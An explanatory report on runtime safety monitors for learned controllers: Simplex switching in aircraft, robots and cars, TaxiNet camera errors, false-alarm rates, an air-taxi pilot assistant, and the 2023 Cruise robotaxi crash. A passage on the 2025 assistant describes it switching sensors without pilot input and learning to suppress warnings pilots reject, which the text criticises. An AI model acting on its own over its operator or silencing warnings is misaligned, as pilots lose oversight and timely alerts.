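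The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which keeps the aircraft away from a boundary on the map. The tests included a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 m), a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 m) and a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. In one test the pilot rolled hard towards the geofence for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft kept flying alongside it.

To enforce the g-force limit, the system capped the pilot's request at 4 g. The measured force still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model's. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate. The overshoots were small, and a slightly lower cap would have removed them, but they show that a mathematical guarantee about the model needs a margin before it applies to the aircraft. The lead author also runs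 a company that develops this kind of safety software.

Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. When the pilot pushed towards a limit, the backup's share of control rose and it pushed the aircraft away, and the pilot's share then recovered. A more forceful backup would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

### Repeated switching

A hard switch can make this back-and-forth worse. The backup brings the machine just inside the recoverable set, the learned controller pushes it out again, and the two alternate many times a second. This *chatter* can wear out motors and control surfaces, and can make the machine unstable even when each controller would be stable on its own.

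The usual remedy is to make switching back from the backup controller harder than switching to it. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Once the backup takes over, it keeps control for a minimum period, the *dwell time*, so that the robot can settle.

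Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, first tested a monitor with two switching thresholds on a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright on the end of a motorised arm. A small neural network kept the rod balanced, with a conventional controller as backup. The monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod, the network drove it towards falling, the backup steadied it and the network resumed control.

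The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state too. They left out the prediction because the computer had only 4 milliseconds for each control step, and the slowest step they measured already took 3.98. They also relied on their estimate of the recoverable set being smaller than the real one, which gave them a buffer of unknown size. The omission caused no failures in their experiments. It is reasonable for a desktop pendulum, but an aircraft's safety case could not rely on it.

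### The price of caution

Buffers, slow returns and underestimated recoverable sets make the backup intervene more often than necessary. Guardrails, for instance, became active relatively far from the altitude floor. Unnecessary interventions are a nuisance for a fighter pilot, and may make a driverless car stop in the road for no reason.

Nesti and colleagues ran into the problem with their second machine, a wheeled rover that a neural network drove along a 20 m course of corridors. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outer zone around it and to 1 m/s when the obstacle was in the middle zone, and stopped it when the obstacle was in the inner zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. When a simulated cyberattack doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the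 rover in the bends, and it finished the course without an emergency stop. But the researchers had to make the zones smaller at the sides than at the front, because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger side zones would have stopped the rover constantly.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of caution in a simulated car. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a simple lidar-based detector looks for obstacles that the learned driving model has missed, without needing to recognise what they are. Its designers proved that the detector will detect anything above a certain height at a given distance, and used this to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also brake for objects beside its path.

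Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the learned model's estimate of the lane markings. The car brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. In each test, the researchers made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Time for completed routes |
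|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both monitors prevented every collision, but no car with an obstacle in its lane finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the monitor could alert the planning software to the missed obstacle so that it could try to plan a path around it. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the software changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

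The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, even for so few runs, but the conditions were easy, with clear daylight, no traffic, working sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic and pedestrians as an open problem, so their guarantee would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across the road in Tempe.

### Hazards with no safe backup

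How well the switching rule works depends on the backup manoeuvre. An F-16 at altitude can nearly always escape by climbing. However, Auto GCAS has to stay inactive during landings, because the aircraft is then supposed to approach the ground. A fixed pull-up may also fail in a narrow valley whose end rises faster than the aircraft can climb. For aircraft that climb less well than a fighter, designers have considered three or more escape manoeuvres, so that the system can wait to intervene until only one remains available.

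The obvious backup for a car is to brake, but braking can't always prevent a collision. At 50 km/h, a car that decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a person steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, the car leaves the recoverable set even if its driving system made no error. A monitor could prevent this only by making the car pass every parked van slowly enough to stop for someone hidden behind it.

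Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example on a level crossing. Engineers can account for this in the mathematics by treating "stationary on the tracks" as a violation of a safety limit. A car that enters the crossing without a clear exit then leaves the recoverable set, so the monitor has to hold it back before the barrier. But someone has to think of that limit in advance. The choice of stop manoeuvre also matters, because a car that pulls over after a collision may drag a person beneath it.

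### What the monitor can detect

The monitor has only an estimate of the state of the world, which comes from sensors and software. If a learned detector supplies that estimate and misses a lorry, the monitor treats the road as clear, calculates that the predicted state is recoverable and lets the car continue. Each step of the proof is still correct, but the proof relies on an estimate that omits the lorry.

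Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because mountains do not move, so the Air Force can map them beforehand. Nesti and colleagues gave their rover's monitor only lidar distances, which it could interpret without a neural network, and only the learned components used the camera. That monitor would miss hazards that only a camera can detect, such as a red light.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that a monitor may use learned outputs, but nothing that the learned obstacle detector also depends on. If the same program cleans up the sensor data for both, one error in it can cause both to fail. The monitor may use lane markings because obstacle detection does not depend on them. The guarantee then holds even if the detector misses an obstacle, as long as the lane markings are correct.

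The risk is greater if the learned model gets both the obstacle and the lane wrong, since the monitor may place a real obstacle in the next lane and fail to brake. If, for illustration, each error has a 50% chance of affecting the next part of the system, the chance of a dangerous command in this case is 75% with no monitor, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with the more cautious Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. But obstacle and lane detection use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or heavy rain could easily affect both at once.

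The problem grows as learned components take over more of the perception. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. They note that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the monitor relies on. They also propose that a learned component should report "unknown" when it is working outside the conditions in which its output is reliable. The component, or a separate check, must then recognise those conditions, which is especially difficult when an aircraft finds the runway by camera.

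## Cameras that steer aircraft: detecting an error and telling the pilot

TaxiNet is a Boeing prototype that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Boeing never meant to put it into service, but researchers often study it because it is a small, complete example of a learned component controlling an aircraft. The camera is on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network converts each image into two numbers. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, in metres. The *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline, in degrees. A short hand-written formula then converts both numbers into a steering command.

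### From a wrong estimate to a wrong turn

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, give the formula for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s:

*turn rate = tan(−0.74 × estimated cross-track error − 0.44 × estimated heading error)*

If positive numbers mean "to the right", the minus signs turn the aircraft back to the left. If the network always places the aircraft 2 m too far to the right, the controller steers left until the estimated error is zero, and the aircraft then runs parallel to the centreline, 2 m to the left of it. This is a silent failure, because both estimates are zero. A constant error of 5 degrees in the heading estimate moves the aircraft farther off. It settles where the two terms cancel out, at 0.44 × 5 ÷ 0.74, or about 3 m from the centreline.

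An error in a single image hardly matters. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that TaxiNet can run about 33 times a second, so at 5 m/s the aircraft moves 15 cm between images. Brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, so errors are dangerous when they last.

### Failures in simulation

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) worked with Boeing to test TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The team simulated about 4,000 runs in varied daylight and weather, starting the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in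 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Many of these starts were harder than ordinary taxiing, so the figures don't measure how often the system would fail in normal use.

Boeing had not told the university researchers which images it used for training, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves. The network did badly in dim early-morning light and failed where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted markings. Its results were also erratic on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the light was good. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

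They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures they had found. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%. The best version was trained on extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway, but elsewhere it did worse than other retrained versions.

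*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the network caused more failures near the runway's edges, where an aircraft has the least room to recover.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the risk differently. On 11,108 test images, the network's average error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. It recognised the aircraft's direction in 96% of the images in which the aircraft pointed left but only 52% of those in which it pointed right, perhaps because of the camera's position on the wing. In 11% of the images in which the aircraft pointed right, the network estimated that it pointed left. If the network also placed that aircraft on the centreline, the controller would turn it further right.

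The researchers put such percentages in a table and used it in place of the camera and the network in a simple model of the aircraft. A program could then calculate in a fraction of a second, without any images, the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. But the model assumes that conditions stay the same, and it draws each error independently of the last. A shadow stays in the picture for many frames, so the calculation probably understates the risk from lasting errors.

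Conditions can also change during a run. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a simulation in which a network trained on clear mornings guided an aircraft well for 20 seconds, until it started to rain. Its estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

Formal proof does not yet remove the need to monitor the network in operation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem based on a network that uses images to taxi an aircraft. The problem joins this network to a second one that generates runway images from the aircraft's position. A proof therefore covers the images that the second network can generate, which may not include unfamiliar shadows on a real runway.

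### Detecting a bad estimate

The most direct check compares the camera's estimate with an independent sensor. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, using GPS as a fallback greatly reduced the number of starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The comparison misses any error smaller than the normal disagreement between the two sensors, and ordinary GPS can be off by more than TaxiNet's 1.5 m limit. It also fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way. If they disagree, the comparison alone can't determine which one is wrong. A check against GPS also can't be used when GPS is unavailable, which is when the camera is most valuable.

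Checking whether inputs fall outside the range of the training data also works for images, using features such as brightness or the number of visible edges. But this check misses ordinary-looking images that the network gets wrong.

Păsăreanu and colleagues searched the network for patterns of neuron activity that, in a separate set of images, had always accompanied an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. Their monitor rejected the 1,983 test images that showed such a pattern, and the average error on the remaining images fell to 1.07 m and 6.39 degrees. These figures imply that the rejected images had an average error of about 1.7 m and 15 degrees, so the monitor did pick out worse ones. But the average heading error on the accepted images was still above the 5 degrees that the researchers counted as a failure.

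After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row would happen about 3 times in 100 million. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures would probably contain it too.

A network can also output an estimate of its own uncertainty. This estimate is *calibrated* if, for example, the true position lies inside the network's 95% ranges 95% of the time. Landing by camera needs no radio equipment on the ground and does not rely directly on satellites. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that the aircraft would combine the position estimated from camera images with other measurements, weighting each by its reported uncertainty. If the network underestimated its uncertainty, its estimate would get too much weight. Calibration is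 also an average over the conditions in the test data, so a network that is well calibrated in sunshine can still give wrong positions with low reported uncertainty in rain.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a check adapted from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs, so it can test whether all the signals fit a single position. Similarly, a network that locates several points on a runway gives the computer more information than it needs to calculate the aircraft's position. If one point is wrong, the points no longer fit together. But if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, all the points may still fit together, so the check can miss the error.

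An easy way to detect errors is to compare each position estimate with the previous one. If the aircraft moves only 15 cm between images, a sudden 3 m sideways jump in the estimate must be an error. This check does not catch slow drift or an error present from the start, such as the constant 2 m error above.

Gupta and colleagues argue that all such checks can fail to identify danger, because an error that is harmless in the middle of the runway may be disastrous at its edge. For each of 240,000 images, they simulated where TaxiNet would steer the aircraft over the next eight seconds and labelled the image by whether the aircraft would leave the runway. A second network trained on these labels then detected 90–97% of the dangerous images at a new time of day, including at two airports absent from its training data. It had learned to treat the runway's edge as less dangerous at night, when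 the lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. When the detector triggers, the aircraft slows down. But the detector is itself a learned component, and the team tested it in the same simulator that had supplied its training images.

The safety filter in *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates a range of states the aircraft might be in and adjusts the steering to be safe for all of them, so it does not need to detect whether an estimate is wrong. This kept a simulated aircraft on the runway despite deliberately corrupted images, and each step took about 0.03 seconds. The protection holds only if the aircraft's true state is within that range.

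### Three monitors for finding a runway

Each of these checks misses something, so combining several seems sensible. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing approach. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by their strict standard, which required the network's box to closely match the real runway.

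One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. A second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, level of detail and edges with those of the training data. A third checked whether values inside the network resembled those from earlier correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the researchers' results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error | Share of accepted images with an error |
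|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected two-fifths of all images to do so, and the network was only slightly more reliable on the accepted images than on the full set. The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. The operational design domain monitor has another purpose, since a safety case may rule out flying outside the domain even when the network is right.

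The training-data monitor was much better at detecting severe image damage. When the researchers added heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and this monitor rejected all of them. The monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise had distorted those values too. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the training-data monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

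Their network was small, and better ones exist. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reviews work on landing by camera and describes it as technically feasible. It also notes that most studies rely on private data or a single simulator and seldom describe their operational design domain in detail, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the results would carry over to a real airport.

### Why most alarms would be false

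A better network does not solve the problem of false alarms. It makes errors rarer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the monitor improves too. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the network is wrong in 1 of every 10,000 frames. The monitor catches 99% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct frames. In a million frames:

- the network makes 100 errors, and the monitor catches 99 of them
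- the other 999,900 frames are correct, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. At 33 frames a second, the pilot would get a false alarm every three seconds on average and a real one about every five minutes.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe signal detection theory, which treats people's ability to tell a signal from noise and their readiness to respond as separate. After hundreds of false alarms, a pilot may recognise a real error as well as ever but be much less willing to check the runway for one. This would delay the response to a real alarm. Wang and Pinto point out that safety analyses have traditionally included the human operator only as a protection against hazards, although "humans fail too". A pilot learning to ignore an alarm is one such failure,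 which the alarm's designer has helped to cause.

Combining frames can help a great deal. Suppose the monitor alerts the pilot only after three alarms in a row, and real errors last at least three frames. The table shows the results for a group of three frames, again with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real error.

| Rule | Chance of catching an error | Chance of a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
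|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Three in a row, with independent mistakes | 97% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Three in a row, when a false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame | 97% | 0.81% | 1.2% |

The middle row's apparent solution, which adds less than a tenth of a second's delay, depends on the monitor's mistakes being independent from frame to frame. If a shadow or a wet patch caused the false alarm, it will still be there 30 milliseconds later, and the benefit almost disappears. Sinha and colleagues warn that successive images are closely related, so they calibrate their monitor on whole runs instead of treating each frame as a separate test.

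Frames taken further apart have less in common, but the system has to wait longer for them. Combining different kinds of check is more promising, since a shadow that causes a camera error does not affect GPS. The system can also take a mild precaution before it involves the pilot. For example, a taxiing aircraft can slow down at the first alarm, as in the work of Gupta and colleagues. A false alarm then causes only a short delay, and the pilot may never need to know about it. Fewer harmless precautions are available to an aircraft that is about to land.

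If an alarm persists, someone still has to deal with it. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that handing over to a human is always safe. Their controller always keeps a fallback plan that does not need the camera.

### An assistant for an air taxi pilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, designed the conversation that should follow an alarm. Their example is an air taxi flying between tall buildings, where GPS can be unreliable. The aircraft also has lidar and an inertial measurement unit, which works out movement from acceleration and rotation. A software assistant acts as co-pilot. This first version uses hand-written rules and no machine learning, but a camera could be one of the sensors such an assistant compares.

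The interaction has four steps:

1. The assistant compares the three positions. It considers a sensor reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, with limits that depend on the aircraft's height.
2. If GPS disagrees with the other two, the assistant warns the pilot, shows the position it believes to be correct and recommends another sensor.
3. The pilot agrees or disagrees that GPS is unreliable.
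4. If the pilot agrees and a reliable alternative exists, the aircraft switches to it. If the pilot disagrees, nothing changes.

The researchers based these steps on *crew resource management*, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. One of its rules is that a warning does not count as delivered until the other person acknowledges it. Another gives the final decision to the pilot in command. In a second scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The assistant then reminds the pilot about the faulty GPS, proposes another landing site, explains why, and offers alternatives if the pilot wants them.

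When two sensors disagree, a two-against-one vote with a third shows which is wrong, unless two of the three share an error. Inertial units drift over time, and many aircraft correct them with GPS. An inertial unit recently corrected with a faulty GPS might agree with it, and the vote would then wrongly reject the lidar reading.

### What the proofs cover

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a mathematical model of the team, including the pilot, and proved nine properties of it. One is that if the pilot disagrees with a warning, the sensor in use does not change. Another is that an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable alternative was available a moment earlier. Three of the nine are that a given sensor cannot be the only reliable one, which follows directly from defining reliability as agreement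 with another sensor.

These proofs guarantee that the pilot makes the final decision, even if that decision is wrong. If the pilot rejects a correct warning, the aircraft keeps using the faulty sensor and every proven property still holds. The proofs also assume that the pilot always answers.

The researchers then translated the assistant's rules into a form that could be examined by a *model checker*, a program that searches a model's possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated requirement. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. The whole process, including the simulations, uncovered nine errors, five of them in the assistant's design. For example, a rule for the throttle covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle could exceed its maximum.

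The most worrying error was that the assistant did not check whether the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. The team model required this check, but the software lacked it, and the researchers found the gap only when they compared the two. This is a good reason to verify the software as well as the design. They also found that declaring one variable as the wrong type had made the checker accept false properties. A successful proof therefore needs checking too, for instance by confirming that the tool rejects a statement known to be untrue.

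### When the pilot does not answer

A busy pilot may not respond to a warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left this case for future work, and Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) addressed it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. They added a pilot who doesn't respond to the model, and the checker found a failure in two steps. The assistant judges the active sensor unreliable and a good alternative is available, but the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees, so the aircraft keeps using the bad sensor.

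The extended assistant therefore switches to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. It did this in simulated flights without pilot input. An air taxi travelling at 40 m/s would cover 200 m in those five seconds, which is a long way between buildings but less of a concern in open sky.

As described, this rule appears to apply only to errors in the most serious range, but the failure that the checker found involved smaller ones. If the pilot does not respond, a moderately unreliable sensor could therefore stay in use indefinitely. Automatic switching also makes the missing check from 2021 more important. When the assistant only recommended a sensor, the pilot had a chance to notice that the replacement was faulty too, but now the assistant switches after five seconds without a response, and nobody checks the replacement.

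It is also unclear how to interpret a pilot's lack of response. The pilot may have missed the warning, or may be too busy avoiding another aircraft to press a button. Switching away from the sensor is probably the better default, because the assistant has evidence against it and the pilot has given none in its favour. The display should then make the change obvious and easy to reverse, or the pilot may keep navigating with a wrong idea of where the position comes from.

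### Learning what the pilot wants to hear

The 2025 version also has a learned component that determines when to warn the pilot. Ganeriwala and colleagues divide the disagreement between sensors into four ranges.

| Size of the disagreement | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never warns |
| Level 1 | Learns whether this pilot wants a warning |
| Level 2 | Learns whether this pilot wants a warning |
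| Safety | Always warns |

The assistant learns separately for each sensor by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn rewards. It receives a positive reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a negative one when the pilot rejects it. A coloured bar on the display shows what the assistant has learned, with red for levels where it will warn and green for levels where it will stay quiet. The display also describes the size of an error in everyday terms, such as within a building, a block away or across town.

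In the learning trials, a script supplied the responses instead of a human pilot. The assistant scored +1 when its decision matched the script and −1 when it did not. The researchers then gradually increased the sensor error to see when the assistant would warn. They report that it learned the pilot's preferences, but the results are hard to interpret because the paper describes those preferences inconsistently. The text describes a pilot who wants warnings only from level 2 upwards, while a table lists different preferences for each sensor, including a pilot who wants warnings about small GPS errors but not larger ones. The assistant's score of 0.95 for warning about small errors in the inertial unit fits neither description. The trials show that feedback can change when the assistant warns, but without human pilots they cannot show whether real pilots would respond faster or trust it for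 good reasons.

Letting pilots adjust their warnings is reasonable, because the base-rate calculation shows how quickly useless warnings destroy trust. But the reward measures whether the pilot accepted the warning, not whether the sensor was wrong. A pilot who dismisses warnings out of habit, or to clear the screen during a busy approach, teaches the assistant to stop giving them. The pilot then gets fewer reminders that the sensors can fail, which encourages automation complacency.

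Even a pilot with perfect judgement could cause this. Suppose that 1 in 100 warnings at level 1 is real, and the pilot accepts that one and rejects the other 99. The assistant's total reward for these warnings is −98, so it learns to stop giving them, and the pilot will not hear about the next real error at that level.

The fixed safety range limits the damage, because the most serious warnings stay on no matter how many warnings the pilot rejects. Its boundary has to be right for every phase of flight. A sensor error that is harmless at cruising height could make the aircraft miss the landing pad during landing, so what the assistant learns in cruise should not carry over to the landing. The operator could also compare rejected warnings with the recorded sensor data after each flight, and let the assistant learn only from justified rejections. If several pilots share an air taxi, each would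 need a separate profile, or one pilot's rejections would silence warnings for the next. Ganeriwala and colleagues leave adaptation to different pilots for future work.

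## San Francisco, 2023: the Cruise car that moved with a person beneath it

A driverless car has no one at the wheel to warn, so its software has to choose what to do when something goes wrong. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with no passengers ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. General Motors owned most of Cruise, the car's operator, which had run cars without safety drivers in the city since 2021.

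Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the crash, with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data. The annex is heavily redacted, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) pointed out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the timelines from the two documents and is much more critical of the car's design.

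### Two collisions

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

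| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 22 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 24 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane while the robotaxi is 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 31 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
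| 0 | 30 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Rises to 12 at most | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | – | A check on the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 m farther on |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk.

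Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake as she landed in its lane. It braked half a second later and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact with her. This seems inconsistent with its own figures, because that impact came 2.1 seconds before the last chance to avoid her by braking, which is plenty of time for a computer. A human driver would probably have braked too late, since by Exponent's estimate people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

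### How the software lost her position

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for 38 seconds before it hit her, and had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. Nearly five seconds before that impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own planned route. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit her, or where she might land.

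The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the robotaxi began to track her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her. By then its software was braking for an unidentified object in the road ahead.

The critical error by Cruise's software was about where the woman was. The missing label did not cause the dragging, because when choosing what to do after a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. It therefore responded to an unidentified object as it would to a pedestrian. In Tempe, changing labels had disrupted the predictions made by that car's software.

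### Why the car moved again

The error led to the pull-over in four steps:

1. The car detected a collision. To work out which part of the car had been involved, the software used the object's last tracked position.
2. The woman was lying so close to the car that its own body hid most of her from the lidars that supplied this position. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.
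3. The software rated the side collision as less severe than a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed still. The side collision triggered an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the location and looked for another.

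The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The position was wrong and the error was not flagged, so this was a silent failure. Cruise redacted much of the description of its collision software, so it is unclear how much of it was learned.

The car also had evidence that something was underneath it. Running over the woman triggered the anti-lock brakes. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them.

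The car eventually stopped because her body was resisting its movement. One wheel slipped, and the mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the car into a *degraded state*, a mode Cruise had designed for system malfunctions. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m) while it looked for a place to stop.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise employed contractors in Arizona to assist its cars remotely, but nobody was watching this car continuously. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision. According to Koopman's timeline, they were connected to its live video and sound within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

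One remote worker described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Another reported seeing the car already pulling over. These accounts come from a Cruise employee's notes of interviews held about a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not question either worker because one declined and the other did not reply. It is therefore uncertain how much the workers understood at the time.

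Cruise later told California officials that the car had moved on its own, and that remote staff gave their first input only after its final stop. About eight minutes after the crash, a remote worker began speaking through the car to emergency crews, who repeatedly told Cruise to keep it still.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. But Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

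Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the briefings and let it "speak for itself". This worked in only one briefing, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, where officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath and Cruise confirmed that it was. Connection problems disrupted the other briefings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, did not receive it until 13 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video shown at its briefing ended at the first stop, and that the DMV learned from another agency that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video at the briefing, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer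 was inconclusive. The law firm did not interview the regulators.

NHTSA requires companies' crash reports to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise omitted the dragging from its one-day and ten-day reports and first included it in a report on 3 November.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). At least for the written report, this admission carries more weight than the firm's finding.

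### Suspension, recall and closure

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles (eight million km) without injuring a pedestrian, but this record was little evidence of how they would behave after hitting one.

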